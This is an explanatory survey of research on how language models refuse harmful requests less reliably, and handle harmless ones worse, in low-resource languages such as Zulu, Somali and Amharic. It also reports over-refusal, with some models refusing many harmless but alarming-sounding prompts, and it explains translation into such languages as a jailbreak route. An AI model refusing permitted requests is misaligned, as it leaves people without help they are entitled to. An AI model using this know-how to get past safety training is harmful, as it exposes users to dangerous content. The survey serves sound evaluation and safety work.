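# Uneven refusals by language models across high- and low-resource languages

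## What does it mean for refusals to be uneven across languages?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that build chatbots on these models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and to answer the rest. The refusals are most dependable in English. If someone makes the same harmful request in Swahili, Burmese or Yoruba, the model is more likely to comply. Harmless questions can also get worse answers, because models more often produce irrelevant or muddled text in what researchers call low-resource languages, which have little digital text for a model to learn from.

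A Bengali speaker with an ordinary question may get a poor answer, or may unintentionally get advice that the model would have withheld in English. Someone with bad intentions may choose a language because the model refuses less in it. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls these the unintentional and intentional scenarios. The word "jailbreak" covers both because it means an input that gets a model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse, whatever the user intended.

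### How safety training produces refusals

Models learn in stages. During pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web and in many languages. The model can then read and write many of these languages, with varying skill, but it hasn't yet been trained on which requests to refuse.

Models learn which requests to refuse and which to answer during safety training, a later stage of training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, list supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization as its typical techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests together with the replies they want, and adjust the model until it tends to produce similar replies. For example, they might pair a request for help with a burglary with a polite refusal, and a request for a soup recipe with the recipe.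 In preference optimization, each example consists of one request and two replies, with a label marking the better reply. Training makes the better reply more probable and the worse one less probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this using a separate model that learns to score replies, while direct preference optimization (DPO) does it without one.

Both techniques teach the model a tendency from many cases rather than a rule to look up, and that tendency has to extend to requests that no example covered, including requests in other languages. Many products also add a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs. It remains unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the classifiers around it, or both, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model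 Forum, an industry body of AI developers (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

The examples used in safety training are mostly in English. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset for preference optimization, consists of English questions about safety with pairs of replies. *MPO* (2025), a paper on safety training across languages, used Google Translate to translate a sample of 100 items from this dataset so that it could compare languages. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, report that developers carry out RLHF and Constitutional AI (a technique in which a model critiques and revises its own replies against written principles) predominantly with English datasets. According to a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, safety training rarely happens in other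 languages, and where it does, it covers a handful of high-resource ones. The brief gives no figures for how much training data exists in each language.

Published safety research also favors English. English dominates the open safety datasets that *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviews. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a significant and growing language gap. A more recent review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), finds that benchmarks, training methods and studies of attacks all favor English. Money is part of the reason. Deng and colleagues note that human work on multilingual data is especially costly.

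A model learns many languages in pretraining, but its later safety training is mainly in English. It may handle Bengali well enough to answer a dangerous question, yet have been trained on few or no examples of refusing one in Bengali. Some of the English safety training carries over to other languages. Where it doesn't, the model may fail to represent the request as harmful, or may represent it as harmful and answer anyway. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by looking for a harmfulness direction, which is a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a request) that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

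### Two errors and a third outcome

Unsafe compliance is a usable answer to a harmful request that the model should have refused. Over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request, as when someone asks how to kill a stalled computer process and the model refuses because of the word "kill". A model can avoid all unsafe compliance by refusing everything, or all over-refusal by answering everything. For this reason, *AfriGuard* (2026), a paper on safety and refusal in African languages, treats the refusal rate as an incomplete measure and favours evaluating both errors together. It also warns that counting refusals can mislead, because a reply can look like a refusal and still supply the harmful information.

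In languages that a model handles poorly, many replies are neither refusals nor answers. These off-target replies are irrelevant, incoherent or in the wrong language. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, attribute the less relevant replies they saw in low-resource languages to models' limited ability to follow instructions in those languages. Deng and colleagues label such replies "invalid", and Akinode and colleagues (2026) label them "deflection" in *TukaBench*, a jailbreak benchmark for African languages.

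The effect of an off-target answer depends on the request. If the request was harmful, the user gets nothing usable, so no harm follows directly, but this doesn't show that the model was being cautious. If a later version learned to write the language fluently without also learning to refuse in it, some of those garbled replies could become clear and harmful. If the request was harmless, the user misses out on help. For example, a parent asks about a child's fever and gets a paragraph about something else.

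Many tests have no separate category for incoherent replies. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for treating safety as a yes-or-no question of refusal, which confuses safety with failures of language. Researchers usually get the labels from a model judge, a language model that sorts other models' replies into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. If a judge has only two categories, it must put an incoherent reply in one of them.

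Even a three-way scheme misses some omissions. Yoon and colleagues describe replies that look fully helpful but leave out information the model would have given without safety training. A scorer would count such a reply as an answer.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers give a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in English, then give it the same 200 requests translated into a low-resource language, B. The figures here are invented.

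| Request and reply | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 90 | 50 |
| Harmful, answered (unsafe compliance) | 10 | 30 |
| Harmful, off-target answer | 0 | 20 |
| Harmless, refused (over-refusal) | 5 | 10 |
| Harmless, answered (useful service) | 95 | 65 |
| Harmless, off-target answer | 0 | 25 |

Harmful answers rise from 10 in English to 30 in B, and useful answers to harmless requests fall from 95 to 65. The model gives fewer useful answers in B even though it refuses only 60 of the 200 requests, compared with 95 in English.

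Yoon and colleagues use the phrase "double penalty" for a related pattern, in which speakers of a language get weaker protection and safety training also makes the model less useful to them than to other speakers. The table is not enough to establish a double penalty, because the 30 missing useful answers might come from safety training or simply from the model's poor command of B. Separating these causes would require comparing the model with a version that had no safety training.

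Refusal selectivity, a measure that Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, use, puts the refusals into a single number:

selectivity = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

In English that is 90 − 5 = 85, and in B it is 50 − 10 = 40. A perfect model would score 100. A model that refused everything, refused nothing, or refused at random would score 0.

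Measurements from Aziz and colleagues show why the subtraction is useful. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused harmful requests at similar rates in Sinhala (41.4%) and Yoruba (43.5%). But it refused 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba, compared with 11.6% in Sinhala. Its selectivity was therefore 29.8 percentage points in Sinhala and only 3.7 in Yoruba, where it refused requests almost regardless of whether they were harmful.

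Selectivity also leaves out off-target replies and the overall refusal rate. It drops by 45 points between English and B, 40 of them because the model refuses fewer harmful requests. Only half of those 40 lost refusals become harmful answers, and the rest become off-target ones. The model refuses just 5 more harmless requests but gives 30 fewer useful answers, because another 25 requests get off-target replies, which the formula does not count. A model that refuses 40% of harmful requests and no harmless ones would score 40, as would one that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 55% of harmless ones, though the two would be very different to use.

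A scheme with only two labels can also overstate compliance. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), for instance, defines compliance as one minus the refusal rate. By that method, the model's compliance with harmful requests would rise from 10% in English to 50% in B, although only 30 of the 100 replies in B contain a usable harmful answer.

Other studies report a bypass rate, which is the share of requests handled safely in English that get an unsafe answer once translated. This rate cannot be calculated from the table, which doesn't show how the model responded to each request in both languages. If the 10 harmful requests that the model answered in English are all among the 30 it answered in B, then it answered 20 of the 90 requests it had refused in English, or 22%. If none of them are, the figure is 30 of 90, or 33%. In both cases, the bypass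 rate excludes the requests that the model had already answered in English.

### What makes a language low-resource

Aziz and colleagues sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers commonly use in pretraining. They use it because the mix of text a given model was trained on is usually unavailable.

| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages tested by Aziz and colleagues |
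|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Medium-resource | 0.1–1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

Deng and colleagues had already used the same cut-offs in 2023, following earlier work. The tiers track behaviour to some degree. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in the top tier to 43.9% in the bottom one. But the cut-offs are a convention, and there is no reason to think that a model's behaviour changes abruptly at 0.1%.

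Aziz and colleagues call the share "a coarse resource proxy". Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its archive "has always been biased towards English content", and it has asked speakers of other languages to send in websites for it to collect. A language can therefore have a small share partly because the crawler has missed its pages. The language detector that Common Crawl says it uses recognises only 160 of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, so most languages have no measured share.

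Even a perfect count of web text would be a poor guide to the number of people affected. Developers and researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, although Mustafa and Wu put its native speakers at about 230 million. Ivanova compares speaker numbers with data availability, rated on a scale from 0 to 5. Yoruba, with 47 million speakers, is in class 2, while Polish, with 40 million, is in class 4. Tajik, with 8.4 million speakers, and Bashkir, with 1.1 million, are both in class 1.

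Languages with similar amounts of text can also differ in their tools, institutions and research. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, analysed 150 papers on languages labelled low-resource and found that the label was based on four kinds of factors: political and economic conditions; people and access to devices; artifacts such as datasets, grammars and software; and a community's say in what others build for it. Cherokee and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, are in the same class for data availability. Cherokee has better digital support even though it is endangered, with around 2,000 speakers, while Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers and the backing of a government and a school system.

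"Too little data" can mean several things. A lack of labelled data was the most common criterion in Nigatu and colleagues' sample, at 39.8%, against 6.9% for a lack of text available online, which is closer to what a language's share of Common Crawl measures. The difference matters for refusals because safety training uses labelled examples. A language could have a fair amount of web text but no examples, in that language, of which requests a model should refuse. Mustafa and Wu separate data scarcity from two problems that more web text alone would not fix: evaluation scarcity, where a language lacks purpose-built tests, and institutional scarcity, where it lacks research infrastructure and people to do the labelling.

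The structure of a language also affects how much a model can learn from a given amount of text. One paper in Nigatu and colleagues' sample gives the example of Inuktitut, whose words are so complex that many appear only once or a few times even in a large collection of text.

Models can behave quite differently in languages from the same resource tier. Akinode and colleagues put both Igbo and Chichewa in the lowest tier of their benchmark, but the models they tested gave substantially more off-target answers to harmful requests in Igbo than in Chichewa.

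## How much more often do models answer harmful requests in low-resource languages?

Published figures for low-resource languages range from a few percent of harmful requests to 79%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies counted. Some counted harmful answers and others counted missing refusals, and for the 79% figure, a request counted as answered if the model answered it in any one of four languages. The direction is less uncertain, as *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a consistent body of work in which models become more vulnerable as a language's resources shrink.

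### The first measurements, in 2023

The best-known figures come from two 2023 papers. OpenAI has since replaced the models they tested several times, so the figures don't show how its current products behave.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test set, in English and in machine translations into twelve other languages. They sorted the replies by hand into answers, refusals and unclear replies, which correspond to off-target answers. The table gives their results for English, Bengali and the four languages they classed as low-resource.

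| Language | Answered (%) | Refused (%) | Off-target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |

Yong and colleagues' figure of 79% is the share of harmful requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the four low-resource languages. No single language comes near that rate, and the average for one language is 35%. If success in each language were independent of the others, GPT-4 would have answered about 84% of requests in at least one, so the combined figure is roughly what you would expect from the separate rates. It applies to an attacker who is willing to try several languages, whereas a Zulu speaker who asks once would get an answer 53% of the time. The combined figure is 22% for four medium-resource languages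 and 11% for four high-resource ones.

GPT-4 refused fewer harmful requests in Hmong than in any other language, yet it answered only about half as many as in Zulu. Often it named the language or translated the request into English instead of responding to it, and the off-target column counts these cases separately. Counting every non-refusal as a harmful answer would have made Hmong look like the most dangerous of the thirteen languages. GPT-4's answers in low-resource languages were often coherent and on topic, though less detailed than its answers to a well-known English jailbreak prompt.

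In a pilot, Deng and colleagues gave ChatGPT 15 harmful prompts machine-translated into 30 languages. About 11% of replies were unsafe in high-resource languages, compared with 55% in low-resource ones. But those prompts, taken from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, were unusually hard cases designed to get past safety measures. For the main study, the team added 300 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, a record of people trying to provoke harmful replies from a model. Native speakers translated all 315 prompts into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample of the translations. The team believed the resulting dataset, MultiJail, was the first multilingual one for jailbreaks.

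| Unsafe replies (%) | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Bengali alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 12.7 |

From this, Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to come across harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. But each tier held only three languages, and Bengali raises the low-resource average considerably. The other two, Swahili and Javanese, average 8.3% for ChatGPT, which is below the medium tier, and 8.9% for GPT-4, which is still more than double the medium tier. The evidence for a steady rise from tier to tier is therefore stronger for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT.

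The two papers overlap in testing the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in Bengali, where they found similar rates of unsafe answers, 13.3% and 12.7%, despite using different prompts and translation methods. Their averages for each resource tier are harder to compare because Yong and colleagues classed Bengali as medium-resource.

Deng and colleagues also measured how often a request got an unsafe reply in at least one of the nine languages, which was 44.8% of the time for ChatGPT and 27.3% for GPT-4. When they added a popular English jailbreak prompt to each request, the choice of language mattered much less. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 72.1% in English and averaged 80.9% in the other languages. GPT-4's rates were 28.3% and 40.7%, respectively.

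### Refusals by tier in three open models

In a larger 2026 study, Aziz and colleagues tested three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages, so about four-fifths of the drop came between the medium and low tiers.

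| Harmful requests refused (%) | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource average | 94.5 | 83.5 | 85.6 |
| Low-resource average | 70.3 | 32.5 | 28.8 |
| Swahili | 86.2 | 38.6 | 22.9 |
| Khmer | 74.3 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| Amharic | 72.7 | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| Sinhala | 67.0 | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| Yoruba | 66.6 | 20.8 | 43.5 |
| Burmese | 54.9 | 40.2 | 29.5 |

The three models' refusal rates are within 11 points of each other in high-resource languages, but in low-resource ones Google's Gemma refuses more than twice as often as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Llama and Qwen do worst by far in Amharic. Gemma does worst in Burmese, and it does better in Amharic than in Sinhala or Yoruba.

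On average, models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource tier. Aziz and colleagues take this to mean that the failure is selective, with models still answering harmless requests but no longer refusing harmful ones. The data only partly supports this, because the judge labelled only refusals. A model that gave incoherent replies to everything would also have a low refusal rate on harmless requests. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, which could mean that it complied with nearly all of them or that it understood very little of what was asked.

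The judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with human labels on 92.5% of 600 audited examples. It more often mistook a non-refusal for a refusal than the reverse, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower than those in the table.

### What the models write instead of refusing

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) tested the same three models and counted off-target replies separately. He also tested Aya-23-8B, which Cohere built for 23 languages, not including Somali. He took 100 harmful prompts from two English test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and paired each with a Somali translation that he, a native speaker, verified. Each cell in the table shows the number of replies out of 100 in English, then in Somali.

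| Model | Refused | Answered | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 → 60 | 0 → 10 | 0 → 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 → 7 | 0 → 12 | 0 → 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 → 25 | 4 → 4 | 0 → 71 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 → 5 | 17 → 4 | 0 → 91 |

Across the four models, refusals fell from 379 in English to 97 in Somali. Incoherent, irrelevant or wrong-language text replaced nearly all of the lost refusals. Harmful answers rose from 21 to 30, although Aya gave more of them in English than in Somali.

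Dahir then reread the 30 Somali answers to see how coherent they were. Nine were coherent harmful passages mainly in Somali, and the rest were short assertions, technical text in a mixture of languages, or badly degraded Somali. Gemma wrote all nine, even though it refused most often in Somali, because it was the only one of the four models with much command of the language. It gave helpful replies to 32% of a separate set of 50 harmless Somali prompts, while none of the other three helped with more than 2%.

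A hundred prompt pairs are enough to establish that the refusal gap exists. Each prompt appears in both languages, so Dahir could look only at the pairs where the outcome changed. Llama refused 93 requests only in English and none only in Somali, a difference that chance could not plausibly produce. Even for Gemma, which had the smallest gap, the 95% confidence interval runs from 31 to 50 percentage points. The rises in harmful answers from Gemma and Llama are also too one-sided to be chance, but their size is uncertain, since 12 harmful answers in 100 is consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 20%. For Qwen, 4 in 100 is consistent with about 2% to 10%, so the sample is too small to rule out a modest rise in harmful answers.

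Every model received an English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", whatever the language of the request. This instruction might have worked better on English requests, which would widen the gap. Dahir also notes that refusal in Somali was low despite the instruction.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Llama-3.1-8B in other languages. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 English requests from HarmBench. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe replies to 375 requests (9.3%), mostly when the request came with background text. The Swahili rate was 10.7%. Aziz and colleagues found that the same model failed to refuse 61% of harmful requests in Swahili. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so their Swahili rates aren't directly comparable, but the Somali results also show far more missing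 refusals (93) than harmful answers (12).

The fall in refusals that Aziz and colleagues measured probably overstates the rise in unsafe compliance by a wide margin for Llama and Qwen. The overstatement is likely smaller for Gemma, where answers replaced a quarter of the refusals lost in Somali. How much smaller depends on how well Gemma writes each language, and Somali was not among the 23 languages that Aziz and colleagues tested.

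### Fourteen requests to Gemini

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in four West African languages, with 14 harmful requests per language. The model refused about 90% of the English requests, compared with about 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with roughly 2 million speakers.

With 14 requests, each reply changes the rate by 7 percentage points. A rate of 35% means 5 refusals out of 14, which is consistent with a true rate from about 16% to 61%. Yoruba's 55% is about 8 out of 14, consistent with a true rate from 33% to 79%. These ranges overlap too much to establish the order of the four languages, which Faruna reads as evidence that the refusal rate rises with the amount of online text in a language.

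The difference between English and Igala is too large to be luck, even with so few requests, but language may not be the cause. The English requests were blunt, while many of those in the other languages used role-play or were presented as historical or cultural research. Because the language and the framing changed together, it is impossible to tell which one lowered the refusal rate. The scoring was also biased, because Faruna's program searched for English phrases such as "cannot assist" and could record a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance.

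Faruna also defines a score called Refusal Centroid Drift, the fraction of English refusals that a model loses in another language:

drift = 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English)

For Igala this gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The paper reports 0.55, the difference between 0.90 and 0.35. The other three scores are also differences, so all four understate the drift as the paper defines it.

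LSR documents a handful of cases, at least one in each of the four languages, in which Gemini gave a harmful answer to a request whose blunt English counterpart it had refused. These cases show that such failures occurred in a commercial model at the start of 2026, but they give very little idea of how often.

### Ten deployed models in 79 languages

The widest comparison so far, Migone's *Global Security Blind Spots* (October 2026), tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages and reported mean bypass rates from 21.9% to 44.4%.

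A bypass rate covers only requests that got a safe reply in English, so it shows what an attacker gains by translating. It also gives larger numbers than a comparison of overall rates. In a hypothetical example, a model replies safely to 80 of 100 harmful requests in English. After translation, 28 of those 80 get unsafe replies, while 8 of the other 20 get safe ones. The bypass rate is 28 out of 80, or 35%, but the overall rate of unsafe replies rises by only 20 percentage points, from 20% to 40%. The bypass rate leaves out requests whose replies change from unsafe to safe. Some of those changes may be noise, because a borderline request can get a safe reply on one try and an unsafe one on the next, even in English, if the model's sampling is random.

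Migone has a commercial connection to the subject as vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data (Welo Data, 2026), which sells training data and multilingual evaluations to AI developers. Welo Data's *Global Security Blind Spots* has the same main title as the paper and the same count of 79 languages. Its *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) also describes ten models and 79 languages, so all three very probably draw on one evaluation. A press release (Welo Data, 2025) names the company's data scientist David Harper as the study's lead author, but the October 2026 paper lists only Migone.

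Welo Data says it took prompts from existing sets, including AdvBench and MultiJail, across 14 categories of harm, translated them with commercial software and had people check samples. The models produced more than 210,000 replies, about 266 per model in each language, and an automated grader marked each one safe or unsafe. The company says the grader agreed well with human experts. But two labels leave no category for off-target replies, which made up most of the non-refusals in Somali. The prompts also included controversial and safe ones, so a reply marked "unsafe" was not necessarily an answer to a plainly harmful request.

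In Welo Data's figures, the rate of unsafe replies rose by at most 25 percentage points from English to low-resource languages. This is consistent with bypass rates of up to 44.4%, for the reason the invented example shows.

Both accounts find the risk concentrated in certain language families. Welo Data puts the odds of an unsafe reply 60–90% higher in the Niger-Congo family (which includes Zulu, Swahili and Yoruba) and the Nilo-Saharan family than in low-resource Indo-European languages. The percentage increase in the rate of unsafe replies is smaller than the increase in the odds. For example, if the Indo-European rate were 30%, the rate in the other two families would be about 41–45%. A language's usual order of subject, verb and object made no meaningful difference. The company attributes the pattern to how much data each family has and how well models represent it.

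Migone's later paper is more cautious, reporting that the ordering of language families is confounded with translation degeneracy. The ordering is broadly the same for all ten models, but the languages where models look least safe also tend to be the ones where machine translation breaks down. A garbled request may no longer look harmful, or may no longer be harmful, and either would change the reply for reasons unrelated to safety training. Migone therefore can't determine how much of the gap between, say, Niger-Congo and Indo-European languages comes from the models. He also finds that the ordering still varies significantly from model to model, even after every control he applied. Poor translation is a weaker explanation for this variation because all ten models received the same translated prompts.

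A company that sells multilingual evaluations benefits from alarming results, so an independent replication would be useful. But the confound weakens the company's own earlier interpretation, which makes the paper more credible than the marketing that preceded it.

### Which kinds of harm and which models vary most

Studies disagree about which kinds of harmful request translation affects most. Across 16 topics, Yong and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages succeeded most often for terrorism, financial manipulation and misinformation. Dahir compared seven categories in Somali and found that refusals fell least for misinformation, by 53 percentage points, and most for privacy, by 80. However, Yong and colleagues counted answers while Dahir counted lost refusals, and Dahir had only 10 to 20 prompts per category. Faruna found no category more resistant than the others, but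 tested only 14 requests across four categories.

Welo Data reports the steepest relative rise in unsafe replies for hate and discrimination, from below 10% in English to 40–50% in several low-resource languages. The relative rise is steep partly because the English rate is low; a rate that starts at 40% can't grow fivefold. But 40–50% is also high in absolute terms, so strong protection in English is a poor guide to protection in other languages, even for the categories that developers seem to have worked on hardest.

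Differences between models are larger and easier to establish. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, reports results for leading open models on translated harmful prompts. Here are the results for five of those models in four languages.

| Harmful prompts that succeeded (%) | Chinese | Bengali | Amharic | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-27B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
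| gpt-oss | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| gemma-31B | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| Llama-70B | 5.0 | 14.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Olmo-32B | 3.0 | 25.1 | 7.8 | 18.2 |

The larger Qwen model answers fewer than 1% of the harmful prompts in all four languages, including Amharic, in which Aziz and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen model refused almost nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss answers fewer than 3%. Olmo-32B reliably refuses in Chinese but answers a quarter of the Bengali prompts. A large gap is therefore not inevitable when a language has little text online, at least for plain translated requests like these.

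The success rates don't show why Olmo-32B did better in Amharic than in Bengali. It may refuse more often in Amharic, or it may write Amharic too badly to give a harmful answer. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) object in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that any single jailbreak success rate mixes several causes of failure.

A small gap between languages can mean that a model is already unsafe in English. Welo Data sorted the ten models it tested into four groups. In the group with the largest gap, unsafe replies rose by 20–25 percentage points outside English. In the group with the smallest, they rose by less than 6 points, because those models already gave many unsafe replies in English. A buyer who chose a model for its consistency across languages could end up with one of these.

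Migone compared ten models across 79 languages but could not rank them consistently. He calculated the bypass rate with three conditioning schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity from the same replies, and nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes. One possible reason is that conditioning on English scores each model on a different set of requests. A model that refuses borderline requests in English has them included in its score, while a model that answers them in English is scored only on the requests it most readily refuses.

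## Are harmless requests refused or mishandled more often outside English?

Tests so far have found little evidence that models refuse harmless requests steadily more often as a language's resources shrink. The evidence that their answers to such requests get worse is much stronger.

Refusal rates depend heavily on what people ask. Most over-refusal tests, including the widely used English test sets XSTest and OR-Bench, use prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, because those are the most likely to be refused. Refusal rates on such tests range from almost nothing to more than 60%, depending on the model and the prompts. Models rarely refuse ordinary questions, such as those a patient might ask a doctor, even in Zulu.

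### Seven African languages

*TukaBench* covers Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba, each with more than 10 million speakers. It extends JailbreakBench, an English set of 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. One harmless prompt is a request for a guide to getting an edge in online exams, and its harmful counterpart is about cheating in them.

Software translated the prompts, and native speakers corrected the results. All the harmless prompts and one set of harmful ones kept their original Western setting. For another set, two native speakers rewrote the harmful English prompts with African names and references. Translators then adapted these to each language, for instance by replacing a Nigerian city with a Kenyan one in Swahili. People in Nigeria also wrote 343 new harmful prompts in English on subjects such as local government and regional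 conflict, and native speakers translated and localized them. The last set mixes English with each African language except Xhosa, as bilingual speakers often do.

GPT-4.1 sorted the replies to harmful prompts into "jailbroken", "refused" and "deflected", which correspond to unsafe compliance, refusals and off-target answers.

Across sixteen models, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 78% in English to 63% in the African languages. Unsafe answers barely changed, from 16% to 17%, while off-target answers rose from 6% to 20%. Individual models differed a lot. The unsafe rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rose from 14% to 33%, while the rate for xAI's Grok 4 fell from 23% to 9%.

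The team also found more unsafe answers when prompts had an African setting, and concluded that tests relying on translation alone underestimate the risk. But GPT-4o's unsafe rate also rose in English, from 3% on the original prompts to 23% on the adapted ones, compared with a rise from 15% to 28% on average in the seven African languages. The adapted prompts also contain more detail, so they aren't exact equivalents of the originals. The 343 new prompts are harder partly because the team used GPT-5.2 to screen out those it easily refused.

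### Why the benchmark adds unsafe and off-target answers together

To check the judge, three native speakers per language labelled five models' replies to the same 50 harmful prompts. These are their majority labels.

| Language | Refused (%) | Unsafe (%) | Off-target (%) | Unsafe or off-target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 38.4 |
| Hausa | 42.8 | 47.6 | 9.6 | 57.2 |
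| Chichewa | 36.4 | 41.6 | 22.0 | 63.6 |
| Yoruba | 26.8 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 73.2 |
| Igbo | 26.8 | 22.0 | 51.2 | 73.2 |
| Amharic | 15.2 | 21.6 | 63.2 | 84.8 |

Models gave unsafe answers less often in Igbo than in Swahili, but they refused only 27% of the Igbo prompts, compared with 62% of the Swahili ones, and half of their Igbo replies were off-target. The unsafe-answer rate alone would therefore make models seem safer in Igbo. Off-target rates alone can also mislead, since they differ widely even between Igbo and Chichewa, which share a resource tier. For this reason, Akinode and colleagues report the unsafe and off-target rates jointly. The combined figure is lower in Swahili, the best-resourced of these languages, than in Chichewa, Yoruba or Igbo.

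The combined figure is the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse. It counts nonsense the same as a working answer, so it overstates how much harmful information people get. It is more useful as a warning about later, more fluent models. On the new prompts in Amharic, for example, off-target answers fell from 50% with Grok 3 to 27% with the newer Grok 4.3, while unsafe answers rose from 13% to 18% and refusals rose from 37% to 54%. In this case, better understanding came mostly with more refusals.

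Amharic also does much worse than expected for its resource level. Its off-target rate is more than six times that of Hausa, which is in a similar tier. The team suspects that its script, Ge'ez, is the cause, because Amharic is the only language in the benchmark not written in the Latin alphabet. Models read text in small chunks, and the software that splits the text handles Ge'ez much less efficiently.

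### What happened to the harmless prompts

The team ran the 100 harmless prompts through eight models in English and six of the African languages. The table shows the averages across the eight models.

| Language | Answered (%) | Refused (%) | Off-target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.6 | 47.8 | 12.6 |
| Swahili | 37.6 | 44.6 | 17.8 |
| Igbo | 34.4 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Hausa | 31.5 | 44.3 | 24.3 |
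| Amharic | 31.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Chichewa | 31.3 | 37.3 | 31.5 |
| Yoruba | 28.8 | 33.0 | 38.3 |

Models refused nearly half of the harmless English prompts. Akinode and colleagues suggest that the models react to alarming words rather than to the meaning of the whole sentence. On average across the six African languages, each of the eight models refused fewer harmless prompts than it did in English. If safety training made models more restrictive toward speakers of these languages, they should have refused more. Akinode and colleagues see no clear separation in refusals between English and the African languages, and the rates for individual languages overlap. GPT-4o, for example, refused 45% of harmless prompts in English, 49% in Igbo and 26% in Amharic.

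Even so, the share of useful answers fell from about 40% in English to 33% in the African languages, because off-target answers more than doubled. The share fell least in Swahili and most in Yoruba.

GPT-5.2 is an exception because it answered harmless prompts more often in the African languages, including Igbo, than in English. It refused 72% of these alarming-sounding but harmless prompts in English and answered 16%, while in the African languages it refused 59% and answered 24%. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 gave far fewer unsafe or off-target replies to the translated harmful prompts, but it refused many more harmless ones in both English and the African languages. Some of its apparent progress on safety may come from a greater tendency to refuse anything that looks risky.

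The translated harmful and harmless prompts come from the same source, so the difference between their refusal rates also measures refusal selectivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 98% of the harmful English prompts and 41% of the harmless ones, a selectivity of 57 points. Its selectivity was 55 points in Swahili but only 5 in Yoruba, where it refused 20% of the harmful prompts and 15% of the harmless ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48 in English and 53 in Yoruba. A model can therefore lose almost all of its selectivity in a language where another model from the same company keeps it.

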